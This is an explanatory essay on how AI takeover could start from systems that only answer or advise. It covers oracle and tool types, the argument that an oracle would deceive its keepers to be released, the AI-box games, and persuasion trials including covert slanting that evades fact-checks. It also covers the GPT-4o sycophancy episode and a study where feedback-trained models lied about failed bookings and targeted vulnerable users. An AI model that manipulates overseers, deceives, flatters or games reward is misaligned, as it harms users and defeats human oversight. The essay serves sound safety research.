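# How AI takeover could begin from systems that only answer, predict or advise

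## Oracles, tools and the question of agency

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Forecasting models and route planners are similar, since people build them only to predict or advise. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain irreversible control over human affairs. Most accounts of a takeover begin with a system that acts by itself, for instance by copying itself to other computers, moving money or breaking into networks. A system that only answers seems to lack the means to take over, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it does. Much of the argument is about agency, which is the degree to which a system has goals, can act on the world and chooses its actions to serve those goals.

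### Five kinds of system

The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper, contrasts oracles with two more active types. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, with an open-ended mandate and possibly long-term aims. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that even an AI with an office job would be a sovereign. An oracle can be as simple as a pocket calculator, which answers questions about arithmetic.

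Present-day AI agents are already genies, if one accepts the comparison in *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026). In one of the paper's cases, an agent asked to book someone into a full gym class found a way to cancel other people's reservations. An oracle given the same request could only have described how to do this. The user would then have had to cancel the reservations personally, and might have decided not to.

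The idea of a tool AI owes most to Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Grace's *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* quotes his 2012 essay on the subject at length. A tool computes and displays options or plans for a person, who decides what to do with them. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculating from the driving, and so can leave the driving out. He also thought tools differed from the oracles people were then discussing. Google Maps has no goals of its own, whereas those oracles were often imagined as minds that had goals and whose builders had locked them in a box.

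A predictor is a model that gives probabilities for observations or text, as a weather model does for rain and a language model does for words. A language model becomes a kind of oracle when someone phrases a question so that the most likely continuation is the answer.

The borders between these types are not very firm. Grace notes that an oracle could be a tool without goals or a goal-driven agent whose builders let it act only by answering. Bostrom's types can also stand in for one another. Someone who asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follows them gets roughly what a genie would deliver. The types differ mainly in the precautions people can take with each.

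### The person in the middle

Answering systems looked safe mainly because an answer on a screen does nothing until somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it, and that person can refuse at any of these stages. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that a safe oracle has a far shorter specification than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each would have to give it their own values, and they would disagree about nearly all of them. Yet they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper still does not call oracles safe, because a clever enough one might talk its way out of the box, a danger that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed at length in 2012.

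Human oversight can also weaken without the AI doing anything clever. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount what contradicts it. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. These studies provide little direct evidence about takeover, but they show that a person who nominally approves every output may not be checking it. Grace also raises the concern that, because people are slow and scarce compared with software, there may be strong economic pressure to remove them from the process and turn the tool into an agent.

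Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection, which *Superintelligence 15* quotes. Very few of an oracle's possible outputs are correct answers to a hard question, so finding one takes a powerful search. In his view, the system needs goals to direct that search, including decisions about what to learn and how to think. More computing power would help with almost any such goal, so a question-answering system could end up seeking resources. Grace's notes on tools contain a partial reply, which is that a machine can select outputs for how accurately they describe the world without selecting them for their effect on it. That seems right as far as it goes, but whether a real system works this way depends on how its developers made it.

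### Three parts of agency

LawZero, a non-profit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, breaks agency into three parts that can be examined separately: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*).

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A bathroom scale can only display a weight. A chess-playing robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send email and run code.

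Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and favoring behavior that leads to the preferred ones. A chess engine is goal-directed in a small way, because it picks moves that lead to a win rather than a loss. Fornasiere and colleagues describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry. Nothing in the rules of chess makes a win for White better than a win for Black, but an engine playing White treats it as better.

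Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A mechanic who identifies a worn part from its rattle is using intelligence, even if she never does the repair.

All three come in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has all of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, credits the framework to David Krueger and Max Tegmark. It concludes that an AI needs all three parts to be dangerous, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues make the weaker claim that removing one substantially reduces the risk.

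The weaker claim is easier to defend. Affordances are hard to reduce to zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* grants that an AI on a sealed computer can still act through its operators, and that skills such as persuasion give it more ways to act, so high intelligence can make up for limited affordances. Goals can also come from outside the system. On this account, a language model that has only learned to continue text has no goal of its own, but a user can describe a character with a goal and ask what the character does next. The model and its user then have all three parts between them.

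According to the 2025 paper, a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal and pursue it. Wiping the memory after every answer removes one place to store that state. But the trained network remains, and any preference that training has left in it is present for every new question.

### Prediction and reinforcement

A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and developers have two main ways of deciding which adjustments count as improvements.

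To train a model by prediction, developers start with existing text, such as the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a cup of tea." The training software hides the last word, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. If it gives "tea" a probability *p* of 20%, the usual penalty, −ln *p*, is about 1.61. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. If the probability of "tea" rises to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.69. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a model that is good at predicting what comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so skewing them would raise it.

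When a model is trained to predict the next word of existing text, its guess can't change that text. If the next word in a sentence about a kettle is "tea", it stays "tea" whatever the model outputs, and nobody reads the guess or reacts to it. This kind of training can therefore reward only how well the guess fits the text.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it the right answers. The model produces an output, a grader scores it with a number called the reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training pushes up the average reward, which is the sum of each output's probability times its score. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the people grading the replies give a blunt one 4 points and a flattering one 8. A model that gives each reply half the time averages 6. If it flatters nine times out of ten, it averages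 7.6, so training moves the weights toward flattery even if nobody programmed the model to flatter.

When humans do the grading, the reward measures how an answer affects its reader. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, see this as a pressure toward outputs that steer people instead of simply informing them. Other kinds of reinforcement learning reward narrower effects. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether the answer is right or the code works. This kind of reward gives the model no reason to win people over, though it may give it a reason to produce faulty work that passes the check.

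Training a model only to predict does not guarantee safety either. People wrote most of the text, and people have goals, so a model that imitates them well will sometimes write as someone pursuing a goal would. The effects of a model's answers can also enter the next model's training data if developers publish its forecasts, let the world react, and train on the results. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for a fixed dataset and a training process in which the real-world effects of a model's answers never influence which model is produced. They call this property consequence-invariance, and LawZero's proposed predictor depends on it.

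Commercial chatbots usually go through both kinds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first train a base model on huge amounts of data, then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, and finally connect it to other software. A product that looks like a pure oracle to its user may have learned much of how it answers from what earlier readers liked.

### What a takeover requires

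*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The lack of a clear path back separates a takeover from ordinary harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by how severe and how lasting they are. The lowest grade is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but does not threaten a country. The next is bounded loss of control, where the damage is great but people can still contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. The highest is strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

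In an AI takeover, people permanently lose the power to switch AI systems off and replace them. This need not mean extinction, since people could live on, even comfortably, in a world they could no longer steer. A chatbot that gives a patient fatal advice has done terrible harm, but it is not a takeover because people can still switch the chatbot off and replace it. The same is true of the agent in Raghavan and Schneier's article that deleted a company's database and all the backups.

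To lead to a takeover, a system's answers must first push the world in a consistent direction. Random mistakes across a million answers push it in many different directions, and most have no lasting effect, but mistakes that all lean the same way add up. Bengio and colleagues base part of their safety argument on this difference. They argue that the disasters they have in mind would require a predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

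A takeover also requires influence over people or machines. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a rogue AI that plans, gathers resources and gains influence over society through manipulation, bribery and hacking before it disempowers humanity. Until capable robots are common, such an AI would need people to keep its power and hardware running. Persuasion could be very effective, especially where power is concentrated, because whoever sways the head of a strict hierarchy also sways the people below. The AI's influence would also have to survive resets, new versions of the software, and second thoughts among the people who cooperated.

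An answering system need not provide all of this by itself. The Singapore document distinguishes an AI's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses those capabilities. A system could have dangerous capabilities but no propensity to use them, and a person could supply the motive. The document also warns that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

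### Four questions

Calling a system an oracle or a tool therefore leaves most of what matters open. Four questions get closer to it:

- Who supplies the goal? It could be the user, the developers through their choice of reward, a character the model is imitating, or a search process that arose inside the model during training.
- Does training reward the effects of answers? If it does, the model can learn to steer its readers without anyone having planned it.
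- What carries over between answers? Stored conversations and memory files are the obvious channels, but the weights carry over too, and so do changes that earlier answers made in the world.
- Who acts? Sometimes a person reads the answer and decides. Sometimes a wrapper, meaning software or a person that feeds the model questions and carries out what it answers, does so without much deciding at all.

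Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it in 2012, shows little sign of agency. The driver chooses the destination and does the driving, each request can stand alone, and the software ranks routes by distance and traffic, regardless of what the driver does afterwards. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* imagined a later version that sends drivers along different roads to prevent jams, uses records of where they have been, and learns from where they actually go. The map could look the same and the driver would still steer, but the service would now have a memory, pursue a goal that no single driver gave it, and be trained with rewards for the effects of its advice. If stops at a driver's favorite places counted as success, it could learn to choose routes that pass them.

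## An oracle that persuades its keepers

In the oldest story of a takeover that begins with an oracle, a system that only answers questions, the oracle persuades those with the authority to release it to do so. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyzed and criticized various methods of controlling an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

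### Five premises

The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. The oracle is far more intelligent than its keepers. Armstrong and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines.
2. The oracle has a goal that reaches beyond its answers, to the state of the world outside.
3. More freedom, such as an internet connection or protection from shutdown, would serve that goal.
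4. Answers are the oracle's only lever. It cannot connect itself to the internet, but some of its readers can.
5. The oracle can predict how those readers would react to different answers.

An oracle that met all five conditions would choose its answers for their effect on the reader. Suppose its goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and its keepers ask whether they can safely connect it to a second data center. The truthful answer is no, but if the oracle says so, there is perhaps a 5% chance that they connect it anyway. If it says yes, the chance is 40%. An oracle that ranked answers by accuracy would say no, but this one would say yes because the connection would let it calculate more digits. It could do this without malice and without valuing freedom for its own sake. It would answer most other questions truthfully, because its keepers are more useful to it when they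 trust it. Checking its routine answers would therefore reveal little about how it would answer a question that affected its own freedom.

Only the second premise gives the oracle a goal; the others describe what a system with a goal could do. Armstrong and colleagues wrote of a "possibly flawed motivation system" and noted the general argument that high intelligence does not guarantee safe motives. That argument shows that a clever oracle could have a bad goal, but not that it would. An oracle might instead only match answers to facts, and such a system would gain nothing from a second data center.

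An oracle could still get a goal from its search for answers, as Yudkowsky argued, or from the reward its developers chose or the instructions a person gave it. Researchers who study AI persuasion write the goal into the instructions, so their trials can measure how strongly text influences people, but not whether an oracle would ever have its own reason to influence them.

### The AI-box games

Long before those trials, people argued about the fourth premise. Many found it absurd that words on a screen could make them release something they had decided to keep locked up. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to settle the question with a role-playing game. He would play a superintelligent AI, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and the two would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. Nathan Russell let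 the AI out in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake.

Yudkowsky then wrote rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. One rule clearly favors the AI player, who dictates the result if the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has said.

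He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two, as he recounted in *Shut up and do the impossible*. Other people also played. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat. A player called Tuxedage reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

Almost nobody outside the games knows what the players said, because the rules forbid both sides to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would insist that they would never have fallen for it. That is probably true, but without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether what made a gatekeeper give in would also work on a real guard or only in a game, where releasing the AI has no real consequences and makes a better story. In the LessWrong discussion *About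 the AI box experiment*, one reader refused to believe anything about the chats without seeing them. Another pointed out that even a published log could be fake.

The choice of players is another weakness. Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing as a safety strategy and who said they could not imagine giving in. This makes his wins more surprising, but these people were also interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it with him. Later players chose whether to write up their games, and they had less reason to report one in which the gatekeeper simply refused for two hours. So nobody knows how many games people have played or what share the AI players won. Yudkowsky's record is three releases in five games. Even if his five opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, the 95% confidence interval for the true release rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

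Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players reported them honestly, the results refute the claim that a person who has resolved to say no will always manage it. But they are little help in estimating how often a real guard would fail. A real guard would have more at stake than a game player, but would also have to hold out for years, possibly against something cleverer than any human opponent.

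### How far a conversation moves people

Recent trials test persuasion on thousands of ordinary people instead of a single gatekeeper. In a typical trial, each participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, discusses it in a text chat with a language model that researchers have told to argue for one side, and rates it again. A control group has a chat that is not meant to persuade, or no chat at all. Researchers measure the effect as the difference, in points, between the groups' average ratings.

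The largest of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by an average of 9.4 points. The strongest model in ordinary form, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by 11.8 points. Chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

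Lin and colleagues published a companion trial on elections in *Nature*. In it, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race, and they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). After three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). By comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

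Effects were larger where opinions were probably less settled. The team also studied about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American, and the models moved opponents of the candidate they argued for by up to 10 points. The shift also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject few Americans had any practice arguing about, whereas most had spent years defending their view of Trump.

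A shift in average opinion is more impressive if human persuaders cannot match it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots from several companies with 30- to 60-second videos of a human advocate and found the chatbots more persuasive. The comparison slightly favored the chatbots, because a video cannot respond to the viewer's objections. The trial also bears on who supplies the goal, since the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

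*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the human side a much better chance. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with either a person or a model (including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average of 13.9 points. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

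The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to the length of a debater's. This suggests much of the advantage comes from how much the models write, since a model can produce 300 words in the time a debater needs to begin a reply.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The 2025 *Science* experiments also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Giving the models personal information about a participant added only about 0.4 points, although popular fears had centered on messages tailored to the individual. Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in training computation. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised it by 27%.

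One of the training methods comes close to the fifth premise of the 2012 argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is an answering system that chooses its answers for their effect on the reader, although people built it to do so. With a small open model, this method raised the persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, enough to match an older version of GPT-4o. With the commercial models it added less than a point on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

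Some of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the *Science* experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack in facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which the researchers estimated would move people by 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. In the election trial, Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts, and most claims were accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries.

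The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 trial against expert persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had given them false information.

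An oracle's keepers might not catch it manipulating them by checking its claims, even though they would have more time to check than someone in a 14-minute chat. If persuasion depends more on the number of claims than on whether they are false, a slanted selection of true statements could persuade as well as a lie, and every statement in it would pass the check.

### Fading effects and real actions

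A month after a chat with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained in the *Science* trial, and about a third remained in the American election trial. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation, the effect of the AI chats had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had almost disappeared.

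An oracle would also have to get its gatekeeper to act, and people's opinions are a poor guide to their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to sign real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The study had 14,779 participants. In the second of its two experiments, a persuasive chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

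Yet the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Supplying facts was among the best approaches for changing minds but increased signing the least, though it still added 16.2 points. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already had. This suggests that the person most likely to let an oracle out of its box is someone who already partly wants to, perhaps because a connected oracle would earn the company more money.

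Signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, but the trial with canvassers also involved a small amount of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a chat with a professional fundraiser. Four and a half months later, neither chat had a detectable effect on a new donation. No trial has tested whether a model can persuade someone to break a rule at work.

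### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Sceptics of AI persuasion point out that researchers pay people to listen to the argument. Outside a study, most people would rather talk to a chatbot about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this doubt themselves in 2025, calling voluntary attention a critical bottleneck.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this doubt in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did this without telling them, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations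 (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 even after adjusting for who received the arguments. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as users with the fewest openings, yet their opinions didn't shift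 any more. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument.

Unlike these users, an oracle's keepers question it on purpose, and their job is to read the answers carefully. In this respect they resemble the paid participants in the other trials. In a side test closer to the keepers' situation, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 users during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced picture and others a rosy one. The rosy version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So when people asked about the subject on which the chatbot had a hidden slant, the effect was about half that of an open attempt to persuade.

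Open persuasion is also easy to notice. Users rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a harmless one for "trying to persuade" them, but the stealthy version only 0.13 higher. An oracle that argued hard for its release would reveal something about its goals, while one that argued softly enough to escape notice might fail to persuade its keepers. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text, so auditors could look for changes in how a system answers the same question. Auditors don't have that advantage with hidden plans, but they would have to read the persuasive text themselves, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 work on expert persuaders lists auditors among the people an AI might try to influence.

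Few Americans have fixed views on basic income, so the field experiment would probably have found an even smaller effect on a more contested subject. But the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and gave it no special training in persuasion, so a chatbot built to persuade might have had a larger effect.

Vargiu and Nai raise a different objection, that real politics is full of competing messages. The model argued unopposed in the trials, but a voter also hears the other side from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. This is a good reason to expect smaller effects in an election. Whether competing messages also protect an oracle's keepers depends on whom they consult. They will hear the case against connecting the oracle to the internet if they ask other experts about the proposal, but they may not hear it if they treat the oracle as the best available expert on its own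 safety.

### One guard or a committee

Even if researchers measured the average effect perfectly, they could not work out from it how likely a particular guard is to give in. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved a hundred and the rest did not move.

After the election chats, about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In the trial against expert persuaders, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. These switches can reflect small changes in opinion, because someone who starts just below the middle of the scale has to move only a few points to change sides.

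A good guard would start much further from agreeing with the AI. The evidence on firmly held views is thin, but most of it suggests that such a guard would be harder to persuade. Views on the presidential race moved less than views on the ballot measure on psychedelics. In the basic-income study, an open argument had, if anything, a smaller effect on people far from the middle, although this depended on the method of analysis. Knowing the subject gave only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

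These results could instead understate the risk, because the models tested are not superintelligent and the guard in the 2012 argument faces a system that is. A rough extrapolation from the *Science* trial, at 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, suggests that going from 12 points to 50 would take about 24 more tenfold increases, far beyond anything people could build. On that trend, scale alone looks very unlikely to produce mind control. But training methods affected the results more than scale did, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for a system that understands people better than they understand themselves.

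The chance that a lone guard will give in at some point also grows over time. A 1% chance each month adds up to about 70% over ten years.

Institutions can improve these odds considerably or make them worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an oracle has a 10% chance of persuading any one member of a five-person team to release it. If each member can release it alone, the chance that it gets out is about 41%. The chance falls to about 0.9% if a majority must agree, and to one in 100,000 if all five must agree.

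These figures assume that the five decide independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they read the same answers and talk to one another. If four of them defer to a respected fifth, the chance goes back to 10% under any of the three rules. A strict hierarchy has the same weakness. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could talk to each member in secret, but left it to others to play them.

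A committee can also wait before it acts. The fact that persuasion fades is reassuring for elections, where voters have months to return to their old opinions. It is less reassuring when an action is irreversible, because a guard may regret releasing the oracle only after it is out. A compulsory delay would let some of the persuasion wear off first, but probably not much, since a third or more of the effect remained after a month. The delay would help mainly by giving the keepers time to check the oracle's claims and hear from someone who disagrees.

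## GPT-4o, a chatbot trained on its users' approval

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the models what to argue for. A chatbot can also learn to choose its answers for their effect on the reader without being told to, if its developers reward answers that readers like. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the model so sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear) that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

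### The April 2025 update

The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement about the rollback.

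OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, scoring replies on several criteria at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

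An example with invented figures shows how giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings can make training favor flattery. Suppose a user shares a weak poem. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 7.1 to 6.9. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, although its score on the main signal is still lower.

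Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked a model that flattered them.

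OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavior problems block a release even when the user data looked good. It did not promise to stop using the ratings. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### The users who wanted it back

The rollback removed the update but left GPT-4o in place. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers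 had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on February 13, 2026, and did not bring it back. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could be a few hundred thousand people. Many of them grieved openly on Reddit, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026). Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

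The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active eight months later, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI was due to switch off the oldest version in its programming interface on October 23. On October 7, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that the company publish the model's weights but keep its training data and methods private. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, so publishing them would have made the model practically impossible to withdraw.

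OpenAI said that users' feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

### Selection without a plan

This could have happened even if GPT-4o had no goals. As with the flattered business plan, training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and here users' clicks supplied part of the score. Each round starts from a slightly warmer model, whose replies vary around that new level of warmth. After many rounds, training has selected answers for their effect on the user, though neither the model nor its developers planned to influence anyone.

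A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how the user feels at that moment. If the chatbot praises someone for leaving a steady job to open a bakery, they may click thumbs-up at once. The bakery might fail a year later, but by then the chatbot has already been trained on the rating, and the user is unlikely to go back and change it.

A system that only answers questions is as exposed to this pressure as one that acts, even if it forgets every conversation. Whether reinforcement learning can also give a model a lasting goal of its own, such as getting a high score, is a separate question.

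### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this kind of training could lead a model to do. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

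The experiment had four settings. In one, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of something harmful, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their knowing. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of traveling. In a third, users were undecided about a harmful step such as taking up smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. The model developed these habits within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models developed them too, including one more than three times as large as the original model.

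Few real therapy users would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with a mix of susceptible and other users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else ordinary advice.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give one point only for encouragement, and everyone else gives one point only for sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 points, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. Giving each group the reply it rewards earns 1.00, so training pushes the model to tell the groups apart. In the main experiment, background notes hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to target them even without such hints.

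Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from standard safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful-looking conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

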